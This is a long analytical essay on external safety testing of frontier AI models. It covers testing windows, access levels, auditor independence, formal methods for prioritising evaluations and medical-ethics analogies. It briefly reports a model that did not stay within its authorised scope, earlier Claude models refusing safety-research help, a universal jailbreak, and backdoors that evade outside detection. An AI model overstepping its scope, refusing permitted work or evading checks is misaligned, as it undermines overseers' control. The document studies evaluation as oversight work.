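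One of these slow studies shows how the time allowed can affect a measurement. Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, with a model's help, and counted the critical failures in each protocol. The groups averaged 8.4 failures with Opus 4 over two days, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 over three days, and 5.6 with Opus 4.5 over four days. Groups with more time made fewer errors, and the group using Opus 4.5 did better than the one using the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that the different durations may explain some of the gap. Because the model and the number of days changed together, nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed.

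The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argued that a few days were not enough for outside testers, and noted that Anthropic's releases now come only a month or two apart. He still thought he would probably have approved the release if the model had been properly tested. It is reasonable to separate these two judgments, because a rushed test leaves people less sure about a model without making the model itself more dangerous.

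### What evaluators told Axios

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some evaluators said they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name these testers or say how many there were, and evaluators have an interest in getting more time. Their complaint is still useful because it comes from several months after the last entry in Chen's list.

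Evaluators also told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model, with a limit on requests, so they soon reach the limit and cannot finish large tests before the release. If four teams equally share a connection that can handle 1,000 long tasks a day, each team can run 1,250 tasks in five days. A team with the connection to itself could run that many in a day and a quarter. Published testing windows do not reflect this difference. A developer could fix this by assigning more computing power to outside testers, without delaying the release.

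The third problem is that difficult tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model has to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company told him that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but would mean testing the model on other people's systems.

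Cisco, the networking company, developed its own benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suggested that when every model scores 95 per cent on a test, developers may be training their models on it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed all three complaints to voluntary access, which he told Axios requires evaluators to stay on the companies' "good side". Voluntary access explains the short windows and the shared connections better than it explains the cost of benchmarks, because a legal right to test a model would not make undisclosed vulnerabilities cheaper.

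### Levels of access

A longer testing period is more useful to an evaluator who can do more with the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* separates what a developer can grant into access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, with each higher level including everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
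|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version | Outline of training topics, standing instructions, safeguards, and statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind each answer | Detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
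| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal calculations | Full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Deeper access can make up for some lost time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1 per cent of the time. An evaluator who sees only answers and asks the question 100 times has about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the dangerous one (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If the answer is short and the evaluator can read the model's probabilities directly, a single query may be enough. But information takes time to read, so a detailed file on the training data is probably of little use to evaluators with only a few days.

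The paper still treats the three kinds of access as complements. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, may be very hard to find from outside, even with the whole training dataset. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and is especially relevant to open-weight models because users will be able to fine-tune them too.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators could use the probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, or leak what they learn about its safeguards. The developer may also change the model so much during the 20 business days that the findings no longer apply to the released version. In response, the paper proposes existing protections, such as confidentiality agreements and connections that keep the model on the developer's servers. It describes AL2 as clearly within reach for the leading companies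 today. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

Almost every window in the table above falls short of even the lowest level of this standard, and only GPT-5's comes close. The shortfall may reflect an overly demanding standard as much as short windows. A team that spends 20 business days on each model, one at a time, can test about 12 models a year, compared with about 50 at five days each. Requiring 20 days for minor updates would use up the time that the UK institute's tiers are meant to save. The levels make more sense as a way to decide how deeply to test the riskiest models than as a minimum for every release.

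### Whether findings change decisions

Even a thorough test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, and the UK institute's examination of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether anyone has. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours of red-teaming. This mattered because the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that might take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but the institute was unable to test the final version properly.

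The finding seems to have changed the safeguards, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the changes worked. Transformer concluded that nobody outside the company knew whether the model was safe to release, though it granted that the new safeguards might be robust. A day or two of retesting would have resolved much of that doubt. Evaluators rarely get a second testing period, and they can't have one if the plan uses every available day for the first round.

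Outside findings may affect the next model more than the one under test. An earlier audit by the UK institute had flagged Claude models' refusals to help with safety research. Anthropic then tested Opus 4.6 for such refusals and found a large improvement, consistent with the institute's own follow-up. Anthropic used the audit to decide what to measure, but does not say that the audit caused the improvement.

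A developer's internal tests can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. The testers and the executives who made the decision both worked for OpenAI, and the executives needed no one else's permission.

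Transformer describes the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president. They included former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Chris Fall, then head of the government's testing centre, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The centre was also peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

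OpenAI withdrew a model because of test results, while the government restricted two models, apparently with little regard for its own test results. One case of each kind is too few to show that internal tests generally count for more. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the UK institute had checked its repairs, and companies do not have to disclose when they overrule their own testers. The account of the government's decision also relies partly on unnamed sources.

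Transformer also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. This is only weak evidence that the centre's tests are poor, because the centre did find new vulnerabilities while testing Opus 4.6, and the administration's ban on publishing the centre's assessments may have hidden later findings. If officials want the centre's work to influence decisions, they could start by requiring whoever restricts a model to state in writing what the centre found.

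### Who controls the queue

Because access is voluntary, an evaluator can choose only among the models that developers offer, and testing one model does not entitle it to test the next. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, and judged it capable of attacking small business networks with weak security once it was inside them (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 5*). Less than two months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute.

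Developers can affect the order of tests without meaning to. Suppose one company offers an evaluator five days with a model and another offers 20, both starting on the same day. An evaluator who wants to examine both has to begin with the five-day model, even if the other looks more dangerous. Evaluators could discourage short testing periods by refusing any below some minimum, but a single organisation that does so risks losing the work to a less demanding competitor.

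Evaluators have some power because they can refuse to issue a verdict they cannot support, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the refusal, which gave readers useful information. But the refusal did not delay the release, and a less open developer could have left Apollo out of its system card. Agreements made before testing starts could prevent that by allowing the evaluator to publish at least the dates of access, the version tested and whether it reached a conclusion, none of which would help an attacker.

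Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks testing should not be concentrated just before release, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Giving evaluators earlier access would also ease the rush before a launch, but it would make them depend even more on the developer, since outsiders often do not know that a model in training exists.

### A clearinghouse for evaluations

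In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. A developer would no longer pick the firm that judges its model, so the firm would have less reason to please the developer in the hope of being invited back.

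The Federation of American Scientists compares this with car safety and corporate accounting. Car buyers do not rely on the manufacturer's own crash tests, and public companies must submit their accounts to auditors accredited by an independent board. The federation prefers private auditors under federal oversight to direct testing by an agency because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed agencies to more partisan influence.

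That argument also counts against the clearinghouse, because it would be a federal body. A White House that can remove the head of the testing centre after four days could pressure whoever assigns the auditors. Giving the clearinghouse's leaders fixed terms or choosing auditors at random from qualified firms would reduce this risk, though a future administration might try to change those rules.

Because the fees are optional, a company that expects bad results could stay outside the system. Developers covered by the Illinois law or signed up to the White House accord would be less likely to do so, because they need an outside auditor anyway and might welcome one whose independence few people would question. Congress could also make participation compulsory. The draft Great American AI Act goes partway by requiring leading developers to have a licensed auditor, but it would not force them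 to follow the auditor's recommendations, as Transformer points out.

Increasing the supply of experts is harder. Accreditation by itself creates no new testers, and strict standards could at first reduce the number of firms allowed to do the work. Steady fees might attract more people over several years. Neutral assignment also has a drawback, because an auditor who is new to a company's systems may spend much of a one-week window learning how they operate. The clearinghouse could assign each auditor to one developer for several releases, then rotate them before the two become close.

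Even if auditors were chosen fairly, the clearinghouse would still need a rule for deciding which model each auditor tests first, such as the UK institute's criteria of estimated risk. It would also need some control over when audits begin, and developers would have to accept that a release date could depend on when an auditor was free.

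## Formal models of how to order the tests

Even an evaluator with access to every model would have limited expert time. Decision theorists value a test by what someone would do differently after seeing the result.

### Expected harm averted

An evaluator can put a value on a test by estimating four quantities:

- p is the chance that the model has a serious problem.
- H is the harm the problem would cause if nobody dealt with it before release.
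- d is the chance that the test finds the problem, if there is one.
- a is the chance that the finding changes what happens, for instance because the developer repairs the model or delays it.

Without a test, the expected harm is p × H. With a test, the harm still happens unless the test finds the problem and someone acts, so the expected harm falls to p × H × (1 − d × a). The difference between the two is the expected harm averted:

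Expected harm averted = p × H × d × a

The four quantities may be related, but multiplying them still works if the evaluator estimates d only for models that have the problem and a only for problems the test has found.

Ranking models by danger alone would use only p and H, even though d and a can both be well below 1. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies and governments rely only partly on evaluations in release decisions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that other priorities may override accurate results.

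The formula leaves out false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a safe model, the public waits longer for a useful product. An evaluator can account for this by subtracting (1 − p) × f × K, where f is the chance of a false alarm and K is the harm from the delay. This adjustment can matter a great deal for low-risk models, because most of them have no serious problem.

### Fitting whole tests into 20 days

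The numbers in this example are invented. Harm is in arbitrary units, and the evaluator has 20 expert-days.

| Model | p | H | d | a | Expert-days | Risk (p × H) | Harm averted | Harm averted per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15 | 10 | 4.000 | 0.267 |
| B | 0.02 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.648 | 0.216 |
| C | 0.05 | 120 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 1.500 | 0.150 |
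| D | 0.15 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 15 | 0.375 | 0.038 |

An evaluator who always tests the riskiest model that fits in the remaining time starts with D. That leaves ten days, too few for A, so C comes next. Testing D and C averts 1.875 units of harm. Testing A and B instead takes 18 days and averts 4.648 units, about two and a half times as much.

D is the riskiest model, but there is only a 5 per cent chance that a finding would change anything, perhaps because its developer has decided to launch regardless or because copies are already in circulation. If the developer credibly promised to act on the results, raising a to 0.8, testing D would avert 6.0, and C and D would be the best pair, at 7.5. In this example, D belongs in the best set once a passes about 0.42, so securing that promise could be worth more than several extra days of testing.

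Dividing by the number of expert-days each test takes gives the harm averted per expert-day. If the evaluator could stop a test at any point and every day of it were equally useful, the best plan would be to work down the last column, spending 15 days on A, three on B and the remaining two on C. Toxicologists face a similar problem with the many untested chemicals. In *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, making a test five times cheaper consistently gave five times the benefit, because a programme could test more chemicals. Making it five times faster helped even more when decisions were due soon. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) also weighs uncertainty, duration and cost against one another.

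Two days of a ten-day test may produce nothing usable, however, and if only whole tests count, picking the best value per day can miss the best set of tests. Suppose the evaluator has only ten days. A does not fit, and B offers the best value per day among the rest. Testing B leaves seven days, too few for either C or D, so the evaluator averts only 0.648. Testing C alone would have averted 1.5. With 25 days, testing A and C would avert 5.5, more than testing A and B.

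The evaluator therefore has to compare whole sets of tests. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack under a weight limit. Four models give 16 possible sets and 20 give just over a million, which a computer can check quickly, but estimating the four quantities for each model takes far more work.

After choosing which tests to run, the evaluator must still decide their order. Suppose one expert does all the work, B launches after five days and A after 20. The expert should test B first, even though testing A averts more harm, because both tests can then finish before launch. Testing A first would take 15 days, and B would launch untested. Specialists also cannot always replace one another, so an evaluator with separate cyber and biology teams needs a separate budget of days for each.

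### A model that defenders are waiting for

A further model, E, is a version intended for defenders, with p = 0.02, H = 50, d = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Its test takes five days and averts 0.45. Testing A and E takes all 20 days and averts 4.45, slightly less than the 4.648 from testing A and B. Testing all three would take 23 days.

Suppose testing E now also prevents 2.0 units of harm elsewhere, because security teams receive E sooner and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Testing A and E then prevents 6.45 units of harm, and E moves ahead of B. The extra 2.0 units are instrumental value, because the evaluator serves the security teams first for the sake of the people they will protect.

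A much smaller bonus of 0.2 would also put E ahead of B, because A and B are ahead by only 0.198. Even then, E averts only 0.13 per day, compared with 0.216 for B. E comes out ahead because B leaves two days unused, and the calculation assigns those days no value. If the evaluator could do anything useful with them, B would stay ahead of E.

Applicants therefore gain by exaggerating. If E's true bonus is 0.05 but its developer claims 0.2, the evaluator tests A and E and averts 4.5, which is 0.148 less than if it had tested A and B. B's developer can respond by claiming that security teams need B too. If it also claims 0.2, E needs a bonus of almost 0.4 to rank above B. Once every applicant claims to serve defenders, the bonus no longer helps the evaluator tell which models defenders need.

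An evaluator can make exaggeration harder by asking someone other than the applicant to estimate the bonus. The estimate should include only the harm that earlier testing prevents. If the developer would give E to security teams untested, or if the teams already have a model that is just as good, the bonus is close to zero. The evaluator can also ask which systems the teams will repair and by when, check afterwards whether they did, and discount the next claim from an applicant that exaggerated.

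### Where the numbers could come from

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to estimate p and H. They multiply how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the chance that the chain reaches its end, and the harm that follows. They do this first without AI and then with a model of a given ability.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If a model raised the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected loss would be $12 million. H would be the additional $7 million a year, and p would be the chance that the model gives criminals that much help.

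There are few records of harm from AI, so the method relies on experts. For each of about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts imagine a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. They then estimate, for instance, the chance that a criminal group using it could develop a certain type of malware. They give a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their answers and revise them. One risk scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, which is longer than most testing windows. Once the scenario is complete, an evaluator can run the benchmark on a new model and quickly read off an estimate. This stops working once several models can solve every task.

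The method's first large application produced rough results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts supplied estimates for one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and a language model playing five different experts supplied estimates for all nine. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In places, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's. The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

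An evaluator can still use rough estimates to rank models if the errors affect all the models equally. If every H is ten times too high, every product is ten times too high and the order stays the same. Errors that differ between models can change the order, and they are likely if one group of experts estimates cyber harms and another estimates biological ones.

Some choices are more sensitive to estimation error than others. In the 20-day example, with the other numbers unchanged, A stays in the best set until its p falls from 0.10 to below 0.0375. The choice between B and E depends on a difference of only 0.198, which is smaller than any realistic margin of error. An evaluator could settle such close cases by release date or at random.

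Evaluators could estimate *d* by planting known faults in a model and counting how many their testers find. Murray and Barrett's team tried something similar with an expert reviewer. They gave him 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the check takes little effort. Past cases are the natural source for estimating *a*, although companies rarely publish what they did with a finding.

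An evaluator can also improve its estimates as it tests. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared strategies using 824 recorded runs of an airline customer-service agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The runs covered 70 scenarios, and the agent never failed in 24 of them. Each scenario had an impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (taking an irreversible action).

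Spreading a budget of 50 runs evenly across the scenarios found 25 per cent of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found. The most successful strategy found 86 per cent. It updated its estimate of each scenario's failure rate after every run, and used features such as whether a payment was involved to estimate the rates for untested scenarios. A simpler rule, which mostly picked the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, found 82 per cent. With 700 runs, even the equal spread found 81 per cent, so good ranking helped most when testing was scarcest.

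These results come from scenarios for one agent, and ranking several companies' models may be harder. The study also used the same impact scores to choose the runs and to judge the results, so it could not measure the effect of errors in those scores. It counted repeated failures in one scenario separately, which favours strategies that return to a known fault, but a safety evaluator usually gains more by finding a new one.

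### Extreme harms

A very small chance of an enormous harm can dominate the calculation. Suppose model F has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a problem that would cause a million units of harm, and its test takes 20 days, with d = 0.1 and a = 0.5. The test averts 5.0 units of harm in expectation, so it displaces the tests of both A and B. If the chance of a problem is 1 in 100,000, the test averts only 0.5 units and should wait. No current test can reliably distinguish these two probabilities, yet the evaluator's choice between them determines how the whole budget is spent.

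Capping H would stop F from dominating, but it would also treat the deaths of a million people as no worse than a harm just at the cap. Murray and Barrett's team recommend modelling extreme risks separately, because their method probably underestimates total risk when rare events cause most of the harm. An evaluator could follow this advice by reserving some days for extreme risks and using the formula to allocate the rest.

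In the 20-day example, reserving five days leaves 15, enough for A but not for B, so the evaluator gives up 0.648 units of ordinary harm averted. The formula doesn't determine whether five days is the right amount. The people in charge have to decide openly how much they will give up for protection against extreme harm, which is better than relying on a guess about F's probability. The reserve is worthwhile only if a test has some chance of finding the extreme problem and someone would act on the finding.

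### Proportionality

A regulator also has to decide how much testing each model should have. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the EU law principle of proportionality to this decision. A regulator may require a test only if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. Their article draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of them work, though they write in a personal capacity.

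A suitable test provides enough information about a particular risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful differences in ability, measure something relevant to the harm and follow sound scientific practice. A test that every new model passes would usually be unsuitable.

A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with less burden on the developer. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and any intrusion into sensitive parts of the model or the business. On a graph of every available test by burden and information, the necessary tests lie along the edge, where a test that provides more information always imposes a greater burden.

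Balancing means choosing a point on that edge. A regulator can ask for more from a model that looks riskier or from a developer with greater resources. The paper also considers how far a developer has created its own constraints. On that reasoning, a company that left only five days for testing before its launch would have a weak complaint about a ten-day test.

The article's example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but passing is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to an expert's real work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval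 and require the other two if the results were unclear or worrying, much as the UK institute moves models up its tiers.

In the formula, necessity means choosing the least burdensome test for a given d, and balancing means comparing that burden with p, H and d together. The paper omits a, the chance that someone acts on the result. It also deals with the burden on the developer, whereas the order of tests depends on evaluators' time. A test that costs a large company little may still occupy half of an institute's cyber team for a week.

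There is not yet an agreed way to measure how much information a test provides, and the paper calls this an open research problem. Its approach is useful for removing tests that cost more and reveal less than others. An evaluator could not use it to decide which of two companies' models to test first.

### Errors in a cheap first tier

Starting with quick tests saves time, but a dangerous model that passes the first test may never get a second. Suppose an evaluator has 200 expert-days to test 40 models, four of which have a serious problem. A deep test takes ten expert-days and finds 90 per cent of problems. If the evaluator picks 20 models at random for deep tests, it will on average test two of the four dangerous models and detect 1.8.

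The evaluator could first use a one-day test that flags 75 per cent of the dangerous models and 25 per cent of the others. Testing all 40 models takes 40 days and flags 12, including three dangerous ones. Deep tests on those 12 take another 120 days and find 2.7 of the dangerous models on average. This is 50 per cent more than random deep tests find, and it leaves 40 days unused.

Overall detection is 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5 per cent, which is the value of d to use in the formula. Even a perfect deep test could not raise it above 75 per cent, because the quick test has already screened out the other dangerous models. If the quick test flagged fewer than half of the dangerous models, the evaluator would do better to skip it and pick models for deep testing at random. Testing could also avert less harm than these percentages suggest if quick tests are especially likely to miss new and severe dangers.

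The multiplication assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same models, the deep test will miss fewer of those that reach it. With these numbers, overall detection must be between 65 and 75 per cent, however the tests' mistakes are related.

Shared mistakes do more damage when they are false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), which studies AI tools that look for security flaws, gives an example with 1,000 possible flaws, of which 50 are real. The first check passes 45 real flaws and 285 false ones, and the second reduces these to about 38 real and 29 false. A second check that repeated the first one's mistakes would save much less work, so *Agentic Security* warns against treating two prompts to the same AI model as separate checks.

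An evaluator could lower the bar for sending a model to deep testing so that fewer dangerous models slip through. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) recommends this for grant applications, because a wrongly rejected proposal is never reconsidered, while a wrongly accepted one only gives reviewers more to read. For AI models, the extra work takes much more time. Suppose the one-day test flagged 90 per cent of dangerous models but also 45 per cent of the others. About 20 models would then be sent for deep testing, but the evaluator would have time for only 16. If the evaluator chose those 16 at random, it would find about 2.6 dangerous models, slightly fewer than with the stricter bar.

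The 40 spare days could go to deep tests on four randomly chosen models that passed the one-day test. These would have only about a 13 per cent chance of finding a dangerous model. But repeating them over several rounds would help estimate how often the one-day test wrongly clears a model, which the UK institute did not know when it published its tiers.

### Random allocation

The formula treats p as a fixed property of a model. But if attackers know which parts of a model nobody checks, they may concentrate their attacks there. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning for this with Stackelberg security games, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds.

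The organisation doing the testing, which the paper calls the "defender", moves first. It has a limited number of reviewers, both human experts and weaker AI models, and several areas to cover, such as coding, medicine and law. It commits to a plan for assigning the reviewers. The attacker then observes the plan and chooses an area. The attacker may be a real person looking for a weak spot or may represent uncertainty about where the model will fail. Each side's payoff depends on which area the attacker chooses and whether reviewers have covered it.

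An invented example shows why the plan should be random. One team can check either medicine or coding, but not both. A missed flaw does 100 units of harm in medicine and 50 in coding, and a flaw in the area the team checks does none. If the team always checks medicine, the attacker chooses coding and does 50 units of harm. If the team checks medicine two-thirds of the time and coding one-third, the expected harm is about 33 units whichever area the attacker chooses. This holds even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as they don't know which area the team has drawn each time.

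Randomising does worse than the best fixed plan when nobody is trying to exploit the gaps. If a flaw is equally likely to be in either area, always checking medicine leaves an expected loss of 25, while the random plan leaves about 33. Randomising therefore makes more sense against hackers, or against a developer hiding a weakness, than against ordinary mistakes.

Nobody appears to have tested the proposal on AI evaluation. Kim and colleagues report no experiments and leave building test environments to future work. They point to earlier uses of such games to plan patrols for Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service, which they credit with saving the US government more than $100 million. Unlike an airport, which has a known set of places to guard, an AI model can fail in ways nobody has listed. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the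 payoffs would be difficult to estimate.

They also propose assigning reviewers to different areas of use, but do not discuss a queue of models from competing companies. An evaluator could extend the idea by selecting models for testing at random, with a probability that rises with each model's estimated risk. It would need access to every model selected. If access were voluntary, a developer could refuse once its model was selected, so developers would have to agree to take part before the draw.

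### Developers who respond to the rule

If customers want a tested model, a developer like E's has a reason to exaggerate its model's importance to get near the front of the queue. But if a bad result could delay a launch, the developer has a reason to avoid the front by making its model look safe or hard to test. For example, if A's developer restricted access so that the test took 21 days instead of 15, an evaluator with 20 days would have to drop A.

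A developer can also move down the queue by ignoring findings. In the example, the evaluator skips D, the riskiest model, because its developer is unlikely to act. The evaluator could remove this incentive by using the same a for every developer. With a = 0.5 throughout, D and C would become the best set. But D's developer would still be unlikely to act, so the evaluator would actually avert 1.875 instead of 4.648. That loss is justified only if testing D makes its developer more responsive in future. A first step with a smaller loss would be to publish the names of developers that refuse to say beforehand what they would do about a serious finding.

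*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that responds to how an auditor divides its follow-up work, and finds that the auditor's choices can create strategic blind spots. A company that knows an evaluator tests only cyber skills could neglect its biological safeguards. Occasional random tests in other areas would make that neglect riskier for the company.

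Repeated inspections make a fault more likely to be found. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks eight of an organisation's 20 controls each year and finds 80 per cent of the faults in those it checks. A given fault therefore has a 32 per cent chance of being found in one year and about a 69 per cent chance over three. The paper recommends better detection or better targeting over hiring more auditors, because automated checks can improve detection at almost no extra cost. This advice fits routine compliance work better than frontier AI testing, where better detection usually requires more expert time. Three years is also a long time to wait for a fault to be found if a model can cause serious harm in its first month.

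Higher penalties may reduce cheating less than they seem to. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the "paradox of penalties" from the theory of inspections. A larger fine makes cheating less attractive, so inspectors check less often, and in the simplest models cheating returns to its earlier rate. In laboratory experiments, inspectors did check less, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. The paradox also matters less for an evaluator with a long queue, which would use all its expert-days whatever the fine.

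These models give general guidance but cannot yet produce a working timetable. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies against people who misreport, but leaves open the case where checks are noisy or incomplete, as AI evaluations are. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) supports more work on such games, but warns that a simplified model could mislead practitioners who take it at face value. An evaluator could start by applying a proposed rule to past releases and asking how each developer could have changed its place in the queue.

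## Ethical arguments for and against putting essential workers first

A model for defenders can move up the safety-testing queue based on an estimate of harm averted, but the people exposed to the models behind it can ask why they should wait. Similarly, medical ethicists have long argued about whether doctors, nurses and other essential workers should get vaccines, tests or ventilators first when there are too few for everyone.

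### Principles for sharing scarce medical resources

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, examined eight principles in four groups:

- Treating people equally, by lottery or by first come, first served.
- Favouring the worst-off, meaning the sickest or the youngest.
- Maximising benefits, by saving the most lives or the most years of life.
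- Promoting or rewarding social usefulness, through instrumental value or reciprocity.

They concluded that no single principle was enough and rejected two altogether. First come, first served favours wealthy and well-connected people, who hear about a treatment sooner and can travel faster to get it. Treating the sickest first can give a scarce liver to someone who will gain little from it.

The principle of instrumental value gives people priority because of the help they will then give others, as with the bonus for security teams. Reciprocity gives people priority because they have already taken risks or made sacrifices for others. Persad and colleagues would use instrumental value only in some public health emergencies, and reciprocity only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses. Their recommended combined system includes instrumental value in an emergency but leaves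 out reciprocity.

In March 2020, *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, by Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, recommended that tests, protective equipment, intensive care beds, ventilators, treatments and vaccines go first to front-line health workers and to others who care for patients and keep critical infrastructure running. It put particular weight on staff who were both heavily exposed to the virus and hard to replace because of their training. These workers were given priority because of what they could do for patients, not because they were worthier than anyone else. Past service counted only when other factors, such as the expected benefit, were equal.

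A test does not treat anyone, so it belongs on this list for a different reason from a ventilator. A nurse with a cough can return to the ward if she tests negative, and a positive result keeps her from infecting patients and colleagues.

### The instrumental argument

The instrumental argument for putting a nurse first has six premises:

1. Her work protects other people from the illness that caused the shortage.
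2. Without the test or treatment, she would work less or not at all.
3. Nobody else could take over her work in time.
4. With the test or treatment, she would be back while patients still need her.
5. The people she then helps would gain more than the person who would otherwise have had the resource would lose.
6. It is fair to choose her for the sake of those other people.

The last premise is a moral claim, and the rest are factual. Critics object that choosing the nurse ranks people by social value, when medicine should value every life equally. Persad and colleagues reply that the nurse counts for no more than anyone else and comes first only because her patients' lives count too. *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues* reproduces a later definition by Emanuel and Persad that calls instrumental value "not an independent value". If the nurse's recovery would help nobody else, she has no instrumental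 claim.

The factual premises must all be true, and a small change in one can reverse the decision. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. With it, a teacher would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving and a nurse 55 per cent. The nurse would also have a 10 per cent chance of returning to work during the shortage, and her work would then save two more lives if nobody could cover for her, which has a 50 per cent chance of being the case. Choosing her adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 expected lives, for a total of 0.65 against the teacher's 0.60. If her chance of returning in time is only 1 per cent, the total falls to 0.56 and the teacher should have the ventilator. These numbers are invented, but they show why a nurse can have a strong claim to a test, which might return her to work tomorrow, but a weak claim to a ventilator.

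How hard a worker is to replace depends on how many others are missing. A hospital can usually cover for one absent nurse, but an outbreak may remove dozens at once. Emanuel and colleagues expected trained staff to run short before ventilators did. California law required one respiratory therapist for every four patients on ventilators. At that ratio, the roughly 76,000 therapists in American community hospitals, working in three shifts, could look after about 100,000 such patients a day, and each therapist missing from a shift would leave four patients without the required cover.

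The same reasoning applies to people who never treat a patient, because a doctor can do much less without a working ambulance or a clean ward. Popular Science (2008) reported a study finding that pandemic plans concentrated on medical staff and first responders and overlooked the refuse collectors, mechanics and janitors whose work those staff depend on. In the same month, Government Executive's *Who Gets the Vaccine First?* (2008) described a report in which the Berman Institute of Bioethics at Johns Hopkins University called for priority for people who provide basic essentials as well.

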